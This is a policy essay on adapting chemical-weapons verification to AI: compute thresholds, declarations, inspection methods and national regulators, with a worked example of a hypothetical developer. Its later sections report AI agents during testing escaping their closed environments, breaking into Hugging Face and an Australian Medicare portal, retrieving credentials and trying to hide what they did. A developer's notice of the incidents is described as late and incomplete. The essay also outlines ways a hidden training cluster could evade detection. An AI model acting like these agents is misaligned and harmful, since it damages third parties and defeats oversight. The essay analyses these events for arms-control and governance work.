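The proposal closest to the OPCW came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 at the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control institute at Uppsala University in Sweden. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recommends a new AI organisation with its own inspectors. This body would resemble the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it deals with industry, but its main source of information would be continuous monitoring, as at the organisation for the nuclear test ban, which has a network of 337 facilities. The recommendation draws on the centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Treaties with many members relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, and treaties between two states 4.9% of the time. These percentages record what negotiators chose, so they are better evidence of what is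 practical than of what works.

None of these plans is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say outright that the political will for theirs does not exist.

### The parts and their counterparts

The table matches each part of the chemical system with a possible counterpart for AI. The last column gives the most specific version of that counterpart in the proposals.

| Chemical system | AI counterpart | Specific proposal |
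|---|---|---|
| Schedules | Tiers of models, by capability or training compute | Runs banned above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored above 10²² (Scher and colleagues) |
| Declarable plant site | Data centre above a set size | Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (Scher and colleagues) |
| Forecast | Notice of a planned training run | Code, data and expected FLOP before the run starts (Scher and colleagues) |
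| Account of past activity | Report on chips, runs, internal use, test results and incidents | Chip register updated every 90 days (Scher and colleagues) |
| Transfer records | Records of chip sales and movements | Tracking of each chip from the factory onwards (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
| National Authority | National AI regulator | National agencies license and audit, under shared rules (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
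| Technical Secretariat | International AI body | New organisation modelled on the OPCW (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) |
| Routine inspection | Visits to data centres | Visits to top-tier sites and after anomalies (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) |
| Challenge inspection | Inspection of a suspected secret project | Automatic trigger when computing data look wrong (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) |

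The list is the hardest part to copy. The schedules rank chemicals by danger, so an AI list would ideally rank models by what they can do, such as whether they could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, as Scher and colleagues point out, and tests afterwards find only the dangers that testers thought to look for. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so both compute proposals use FLOP as a stand-in for danger, much as the Convention uses tonnage for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Tonnage roughly indicates what a plant could make, regardless of what it makes now.

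Unlike the chemical thresholds, a FLOP threshold goes out of date quickly. Thirty tonnes of phosgene are as dangerous now as they were in 1997, but better training methods let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than the previous best. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their international body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it. The States Parties to the Convention took 22 years to change the schedules for the first time.

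Lawmakers and researchers also disagree on where the threshold should be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below both legal thresholds but above the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Their limit is lower because they want to stop AI progress, while the two laws only require developers to manage risks.

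The limit of 16 H100 chips is easier to defend. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own them by accident. Running at full speed, the chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and some 20 years to reach 10²⁵. A company that wanted to train a large model in secret would need thousands more chips, which are harder to hide.

The draft treaty also has a counterpart to the Convention's purpose test, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Under the Convention, a chemical company can hold any quantity that fits its peaceful purpose. Scher and colleagues' draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the international body would have to authorise them first.

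Timing matters more for AI than for chemicals. A developer can finish a large run in a few months, so a report due the following March could arrive after the company had trained the model, released it and begun work on the next one. This is why Scher and colleagues want details of each run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. Such approval is closer to a licence for a Schedule 1 facility than to an ordinary declaration.

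### One developer's year

Suppose a company called Larkfield owns a data centre with 150,000 H100 chips and rents another 50,000 from a cloud company. The table shows what Larkfield might declare for 2026. The last column shows whether an outsider could check the entry against a record that Larkfield did not write.

| Entry | Larkfield's declaration | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 150,000 at one site | Yes: the seller's delivery records |
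| Chips rented | 50,000 | Yes: the cloud company's bills |
| Electricity used at its own site | 1.6 terawatt-hours | Yes: the power company's meter |
| Models released | 2 | Yes: the public can use them |
| Training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3, of 6 × 10²⁶, 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Partly: the number of chips sets an upper limit |
| Large runs planned for 2027 | 1, of 10²⁷ FLOP | Partly: chip orders and power contracts |
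| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 12 per released model, with 2 results above the company's warning level | Partly: an outside laboratory can repeat them |
| Incidents | 6, of which 2 affected other companies' computers | Partly: the victims may report those 2 |
| Unreleased models in internal use | 1, for seven months, using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

The entries about equipment are the easiest to check. If the seller's records showed 170,000 chips delivered to Larkfield, a regulator would ask where the other 20,000 were. The same comparison fails for 70% of the large chemical transfers reported to the OPCW, partly because a tonne of solvent can be measured in several ways. It should work better for chips, because a few companies sell most of them and each chip can carry a serial number, which the draft treaty would have governments record. The two sides would still have to agree in advance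 on how to count chips that are in transit, leased or broken. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until officials had certified its destruction.

Electricity use provides a second check on the same site. Larkfield's figure of 1.6 terawatt-hours means an average draw of about 183 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling. Another 20,000 chips in the building would add about 24 megawatts, or 13%, which the power company's meter would show. The meter would not register extra chips in another city, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues would collect data from whole power grids, along with records of chip exports and patterns in cloud use.

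None of these records reveals what the chips were computing. At a chemical plant, inspectors would turn to a mass balance, and they could try something similar here. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision Scher and colleagues use for their thresholds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, and chips in real use reach only part of their top speed. If Larkfield's average was 40%, its 200,000 chips performed:

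200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

On the other side of the balance are the uses that Larkfield reports:

| Use | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Three large training runs | 8.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Smaller experiments | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Answering customers' requests | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Internal use of the unreleased model | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Total | 2.25 × 10²⁷ |

The gap is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 25 training runs at the European threshold. But it disappears if the chips averaged 36% of their top speed instead of 40%, so an innocent error in one estimate can be as large as a major secret run. Inspectors would ask about 2 tonnes missing from a site with 34 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but a tenth of a developer's computation for the year could go missing without giving anyone good reason for suspicion.

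Computing power also differs from precursors because it isn't used up. A chip used to answer customers' questions in the morning can train a new model in the afternoon, whereas thiodiglycol that has gone into plastics can't go into mustard gas. In this respect, a data centre is more like an OCPF, whose reactors can switch products, than a stock of precursor. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need the data centre's own logs or devices attached to the chips. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

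Internal use is the hardest entry for outsiders to check. Customers don't see the unreleased model, outside laboratories can't test it without Larkfield's help, and the electricity it uses can't be told apart from the rest. Internal use may also be the most important entry, because a developer's best model is often unreleased. Apart from an inspection, the most likely source of a correction is an employee. Scher and colleagues therefore include whistleblower protection in their verification plan, which has no close counterpart in routine chemical inspections.

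### Certifying governments instead of companies

An older paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, "not firms or AI projects". Each government would regulate its own developers, so none of Larkfield's figures would go abroad. The organisation would check whether each government's rules and enforcement met a common minimum.

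*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) models its regime on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips. A country might have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. In that case, a government that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk exclusion too.

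The plan resembles one part of the chemical system, though Trager and colleagues modelled it on other institutions. The OPCW already judges whether each member has the seven basic kinds of national law. But the 27 States Parties with no implementing law keep their votes, and they can still trade scheduled chemicals with other members because the Convention restricts trade only with countries outside it. Trager and colleagues would restrict trade with any country whose rules are inadequate, which would give a slow parliament a much stronger reason to act.

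Their approach also protects secrets, because only domestic officials would deal with a developer and foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn how it trains its models. Governments that host leading developers might find this easier to accept. But the organisation would learn little about any particular model. If a regulator were lenient with an important national company, the certifiers would have to find this out from the regulator's files. The plan partly addresses this by letting governments ask for help monitoring firms, but a government that was protecting a company would be unlikely to ask.

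The threat of losing market access is also weak against the country with the biggest market. Excluding a small country from the AI trade would mainly hurt that country, but excluding the United States would cut every other member off from many of the best models. The Convention's trade penalties helped persuade American companies to support it because most of their customers were in countries that were going to join. For the same pressure to work, an AI scheme would need the leading countries among its founders.

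### Europe's AI Office

The European Union already has something close to a National Authority for AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It must also report serious incidents and keep technical documentation that includes figures for training compute and energy.

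The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can require a developer to provide documents and any other information needed to show that it complies with the AI Act. If that is not enough, the Office can evaluate the model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has a far weaker power to enforce chemical declarations, with a fine of up to $5,000 per violation for failing to report.

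The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. In some, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests to model developers were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission has started with this milder tool, though it can also issue more formal requests by decision.

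In October the Office turned its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains, but it does not exempt tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act begins to apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court rejected that reading, the Office would largely lack authority over the entry for unreleased models in Larkfield's declaration.

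On 6 November the Office sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports but that these gave her officials no overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Companies cannot report information they do not have, so a useful declaration system would also have to require developers to keep adequate logs. Britain already makes it an offence for chemical firms not to keep adequate records.

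The Office would still be an incomplete National Authority. The Convention covers a state's military laboratories as well as its companies, but the AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Similar exemptions recur in other countries' laws, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and the rules for military AI are often unpublished. A developer could therefore declare a model it sold to hospitals without declaring a version it made for an army.

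### Voluntary reporting in Washington and London

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles chemical declarations, proposed that AI developers report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on very large computing clusters. The bureau's experience with chemical plants would have helped it administer the rule. The proposal rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the rule never became final.

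The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models (including for chemical threats), a team to check that the controls work, and outside scrutiny. The vice president praised this as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

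Deadlines followed on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance. None of these milestones is a report to the government. An auditor may find serious problems, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

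An official body to receive such reports may yet emerge. In October 2026, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It is due to coordinate federal work on AI and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. A National Authority also has a coordinating role, but the Force was set up to keep America ahead in AI and may not want to collect unwelcome figures from the companies it relies on to do that.

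The technical skill is mostly in two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Both test models before release by agreement with developers. This gives them closer access to some models than a declaration form would, and a company has some reason to be open with testers who may find dangerous faults. But a developer that disliked the results could withdraw. In Britain, a university that works with a Schedule 1 chemical must answer the government's questions by law, while a company that trains a frontier model can decline the institute's tests.

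### State laws and China's filing rules

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The requirement to send summaries is the closest existing rule to the last row of Larkfield's table, though the developer writes them and no inspector checks them.

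New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will provide oversight. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that publishing a risk plan falls far short of what is needed, and that companies should submit the results of their weapons-related tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He notes that companies usually publish more about whether their models could help start a pandemic than about whether they could help with a chemical attack.

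A state office can question a developer that does business in its state, but it is also limited as a national authority because it cannot represent the United States in an international organisation or admit foreign inspectors under a treaty. But a federal authority might collect the reports that developers already write for California and add what an international body needed, much as customs records supplement chemical declarations.

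China requires companies to file before a model is in wide public use. Under rules issued in 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This gives the regulator names, descriptions and test results for many models, and it can keep a service off the market. But the rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. They were also written largely to control the content these services produce, so a filing may reveal more about political content than about training compute.

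China has a working registry and the EU has a regulator that can impose large fines, while American rules depend mostly on two states. No institution collects the figures internationally. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that Brussels was looking towards a global AI deal after the American elections in November. The EU could at least contribute people who have thought about how to design one, such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and co-wrote the plan to certify countries.

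### What the OPCW can ask of AI companies

The OPCW has an interest in AI models that can help someone design or make a toxic chemical, but it has no power over their developers. A model is not a toxic chemical or a precursor, so it cannot be listed in the Convention's schedules, and a company that trains one has nothing to declare under the Convention. Article I forbids states to assist anyone, "in any way", with a banned activity, and national laws extend the ban to people and companies. A developer who knowingly helped to make a chemical weapon could therefore be prosecuted, but the ban gives the OPCW no right to examine a model beforehand.

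The OPCW's scientific advisers set out what the organisation should do in their report of March 2026. They cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. They are also concerned about cloud laboratories, where a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry out the chemistry. One survey identified 15 organisations that run them. A customer who combined such a laboratory with an AI planning tool might never buy the precursors or handle the equipment, so the purchases that investigators normally look for would be incomplete evidence.

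The OPCW's advisers mainly recommend outreach. The Secretariat would keep a current list of companies offering AI tools that plan chemical syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The OPCW would then "attempt to raise awareness" among these companies. It could encourage them to verify their customers' identities, block requests for prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The advisers also suggest partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

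Another recommendation is a list of warning signs for national authorities to use. Examples include unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis platform, sensitive requests from users who hide their identities, and rapid work on new precursors with no clear commercial reason. The companies hold most of this evidence in their logs. A National Authority would need their cooperation or a law that let it demand the records, and the seven initial measures do not clearly provide such a law.

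None of the report's 16 recommendations would require AI companies to declare their models or admit inspectors. This is sensible, since the OPCW's members have given it no mandate for either and it struggles to pay for its existing inspections. But it leaves the OPCW dependent on developers' goodwill. Some developers have reasons to cooperate. Anthropic has advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly sought to fill a similar post, as Sofi notes. These specialists could warn the OPCW about a new kind of misuse long before a government did, but they answer to their employers.

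Cloud laboratories, by contrast, handle chemicals, so the Convention already applies to them. One that made more than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year would have to appear in its government's declaration, even if the instructions came from an AI system abroad. Most would make far less, so their oversight would fall to national licensing. A government that wanted to act on the advisers' concerns could start by checking whether its National Authority knows which cloud laboratories operate in the country and who their customers are.

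## How far the chemical model fits AI developers

A treaty drafter could adapt most of the chemical rules to AI by replacing the chemical terms with AI ones. Whether the adapted rules would work depends on conditions that the chemical negotiators could mostly take for granted. Eight of these conditions matter most, and only the first is clearly easier to meet for AI than for chemicals.

### A few developers instead of thousands of plants

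The OPCW has about 5,000 industrial facilities to inspect and makes 200 visits a year, so an average OCPF waits 32 years for an inspection. Far fewer companies train frontier models. Six signed the White House accord, and even if there are 20 worldwide, which is a guess, the same 200 visits would allow ten a year for each developer. Inspectors could get to know every large data centre and would not need to choose sites by random draw.

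The small number of frontier developers makes enforcement harder, though. A government can prosecute one solvent maker with little notice outside the industry, but suspending one of its few frontier developers might give the lead to a foreign rival. Inspectors who visit the same company ten times a year may also grow too friendly with its staff. Despite these drawbacks, a regulator who knows of a violation and hesitates to act is still better placed than one who won't visit for three decades.

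A bigger doubt is whether the number will stay small, because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

### A threshold that weakens every year

The faster training methods improve, the faster a compute threshold weakens. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵/*r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The true rate is uncertain, so the table uses two assumed values of *r*. It also shows how long the training would take at full speed on 16 H100 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered.

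| Years from now | FLOP needed, *r* = 2 | Time on 16 chips | FLOP needed, *r* = 3 | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 20 years | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 years |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.5 months | 4.1 × 10²² | 1 month |

Real training would take longer, since chips never run at full speed and some new methods may only help on large clusters. Even at the slower rate, an unregistered group of chips would be able to train, in five years, a model that European Union law treats today as a possible systemic risk. If chemistry worked this way, a plant that now needs 30 tonnes of a precursor for a batch of nerve agent would need less than one tonne in five years.

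The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for doing so. Under one proposal, member states would meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, while other researchers think it might need revising every couple of months. A technical body could revise it that often if governments delegated the decision to it.

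Lowering the compute threshold, however, brings in more companies, universities and eventually hobbyists, so the regime gradually loses the advantage of having few developers to watch. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds starting anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include later refinement and the compute a model uses to answer questions. A threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it can't go unrevised for decades the way the Convention's tonnage thresholds have.

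### Yearly reports and thirteen-hour break-ins

If a developer released models a few weeks apart, a yearly declaration would be out of date by the time it arrived. The chemical inspection methods of 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, and they expect methods for inspecting AI to need continuous revision.

A trained model can act in less time than the shortest notice for a routine chemical inspection, which is 24 hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours.

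Declarations need not be annual. The Convention requires governments to report activity they had not forecast at a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site five days before it begins. An AI treaty could similarly require reports after particular events, such as the start of a large training run, a worrying test result or a break-in. Such rules are easy to write, but the receiving office would need people who could read a report the same day. The OPCW gives governments 90 days to send a first answer to its questions about a declaration.

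### What an inspector could establish about a training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's work into two jobs. The first is to check that the developer's declared computing produced the models the developer says it did, and that those models have the claimed properties. The second is to check that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. Their study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. It is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not had formal peer review.

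They describe six ways to get evidence, which the table groups into five rows.

| Source of evidence | What it might show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A log of what each chip ran | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that tap the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared task | Engineers still have to develop the analysis and perhaps the devices |
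| Power meters and other sensors, with repeat runs | Whether the declared work is genuine and adds up to the site's total | Code or data may be designed to fool the repeat run |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What the staff know | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or false declarations | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Repeating part of a training run is the closest AI equivalent to analysing a chemical sample in a laboratory. A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could pick an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, and run the declared code and data on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, the developer probably trained that stretch as it declared. A developer that didn't know which interval the inspector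 would pick would need all of them to pass the check, just as a warehouse operator would if the inspector chose rooms at random.

A successful repeat shows that the declared run took place, but the chips may have done other work as well. Only a balance of the whole site's computing could rule that out, and in the Larkfield example, uncertainty about how hard the chips had worked left a tenth of the year's total unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of chip utilization among the unsolved research problems.

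*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) concludes that inspectors visiting a data centre could assess its size, but would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Inspectors would also have to find hidden sites. Satellites can detect the heat from a large cluster, but its owner could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, place the cluster inside a power station to disguise its electricity use, or spread the chips over several small sites.

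Baker and colleagues believe that governments could eventually become confident in these checks, but they warn that a determined state could probably evade the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and nobody can give a tested error rate for the whole system.

Chemical inspectors also depend on company records, and they took samples on only six of their 200 visits in 2024. An AI inspectorate could start with interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology, and with counting chips. These would give it reasonable evidence about equipment and some testimony about its use. But if it had doubts about a training run, it would have to rely on methods that are still at the research stage, whereas chemical inspectors can test the contents of a tank with established methods.

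### Copies that leave nothing missing

A mass balance works for chemicals because the same material cannot be in two places at once. It would not work for a trained model, which is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied without changing the original. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Customs officers would have no quantity to record, so governments could not compare one country's exports with another's imports.

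In the Hugging Face case, for example, the agents downloaded source code and other information, and Hugging Face still had all of it afterwards. An intruder can leave traces in computer logs, but someone has to keep and read the logs to find them. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

Controls on chips offer some protection even after someone steals a model's weights, because the thief needs many chips to serve many users. They do much less against a small group that wants help with a single attack, because the group needs only enough computing power to answer its own questions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no later declaration can account for all the copies.

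An AI regime would have to put far more effort than the OPCW does into preventing the first loss of a model's weights. Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors examine a developer's information security as well as its models. Inspections would themselves add to the risk, since every person or device with access to the weights is another way for them to leak. A leak by an inspector could give a dangerous model to the people the treaty was meant to keep it from, whereas a chemical inspector who reveals a process temperature costs a company money.

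### Inspectors with no ban to enforce

OPCW inspectors check compliance with a ban that states had already accepted. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also grew out of agreement about a danger, which the atomic bombs of the Second World War had made plain. Experts still argue about whether, when and how advanced AI will threaten global security. States have agreed on broad principles and voluntary commitments, but they have not agreed to ban any kind of model.

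Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. They overstate the contrast a little. Their example is sarin, which has almost no civilian use, but most plants that OPCW inspectors visit make ordinary products. The Convention's purpose test also requires judgement. Still, chemists who disagree about a plant's purpose can usually agree on which chemicals it holds.

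Tests of AI models provide no such common ground. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that they cannot certify a system as safe. They also cannot easily prove that a model is dangerous, because one that passes a test of biological knowledge may still be no help to an amateur in a laboratory, although one that fails probably can't help someone make a biological weapon. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggests designing tests that would settle the matter for politicians, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with a model's help. Others would put the burden on developers to show that a model is safe. A treaty would have to choose between these approaches, and that choice would determine how it treats every model with unclear test results.

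States can impose a duty to report before they reach any such agreement. Many countries already prohibit breaking into computers, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australia is one of them. States could agree that developers must report whenever a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. This would not settle whether anyone may train more powerful models, but it would give a national authority a defined set of reports to collect.

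### Companies and governments that want the product

American chemical manufacturers had little to lose from a ban on weapons they no longer made. An AI developer's main product, by contrast, is its frontier model, so a rule that delayed or forbade the next one would threaten its business.

Governments want the models too, and the money they bring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California has attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's projected deficit into a surplus. Australia's government is keen to attract research spending by American AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

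These interests have not given AI developers immunity. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, and Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Some developers have also asked for restraint. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. Like the chemical companies, these developers may have wanted their competitors to carry the same burden.

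Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would back mandatory reporting of breaches. Such reports are embarrassing but place little burden on a company. The test of a comparison with the chemical industry would be whether developers accepted inspectors who could stop a profitable model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump have opposed even new safety laws. The chemical precedent is therefore encouraging for reporting duties but offers little evidence about limits on training.

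### What it would cost to hire inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the IAEA at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and pay for senior engineers at frontier AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. At those rates, the best-paid inspector earns about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid engineer. Few private employers compete for chemical inspectors, but an AI inspector who could find a hidden training run would also be qualified to work for a developer. A developer that hired one would also learn how inspections work.

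Money could solve much of this. Fifty inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which is tiny compared with the investment in AI. But it is roughly a quarter of the OPCW's budget, which its members are not currently paying in full. International organisations would also find it awkward to pay one group of staff several times as much as everyone else.

Not every inspector needs to be able to train a frontier model. Technicians can check serial numbers and power meters, and people with police or audit experience can interview employees. A small number of highly paid specialists could design the tests and handle the hard cases. The new body should also avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on most staff, which would force specialists out just as they became useful and push them towards the companies they had been inspecting.

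### Two break-ins and who knew about them

OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 and into Hugging Face in July. Both break-ins happened during the company's training and testing, with models that lacked the safeguards of its public products. The two cases show what a developer knew, when it knew it, and how a government found out.

The Hugging Face case began weeks before the attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. By 26 May, models had used a flaw to reach the internet, and one of the company's teams noticed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI has conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

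In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an agent a research question about government spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and got around the portal's blocks. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

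The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official e-mails and messages.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents as the cause | 20 July | By 12 August |
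| OpenAI gives notice | 21 July, in a public statement | 10 September, by e-mail to the agency |
| Days from break-in to notice | 8 to 10 | 84 |

Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose agent it was. The announcement put pressure on whoever was responsible to come forward. The Australian agency had not noticed the June break-in, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack led the company to review billions of earlier runs. OpenAI says it took four weeks to report the break-in after finding it because it was "validating and investigating the facts".

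The notice then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws and that staff checked once a day. They saw the e-mail after a day and a half, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the case only on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it.

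The first notice was also wrong, or at least incomplete, in one respect. In that e-mail, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). The company's later statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Marles had meanwhile described the agents' contact with three other public bodies as "entirely normal", but according to OpenAI's statement, agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system.

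### What a deadline would have changed

Under the Convention's reporting timetable, OpenAI's report covering June 2026 would have been due on 31 March 2027, 286 days after the Medicare break-in. The company gave notice after 84 days, which Australia's prime minister called far too late, so copying the chemical timetable would have made the delay worse.

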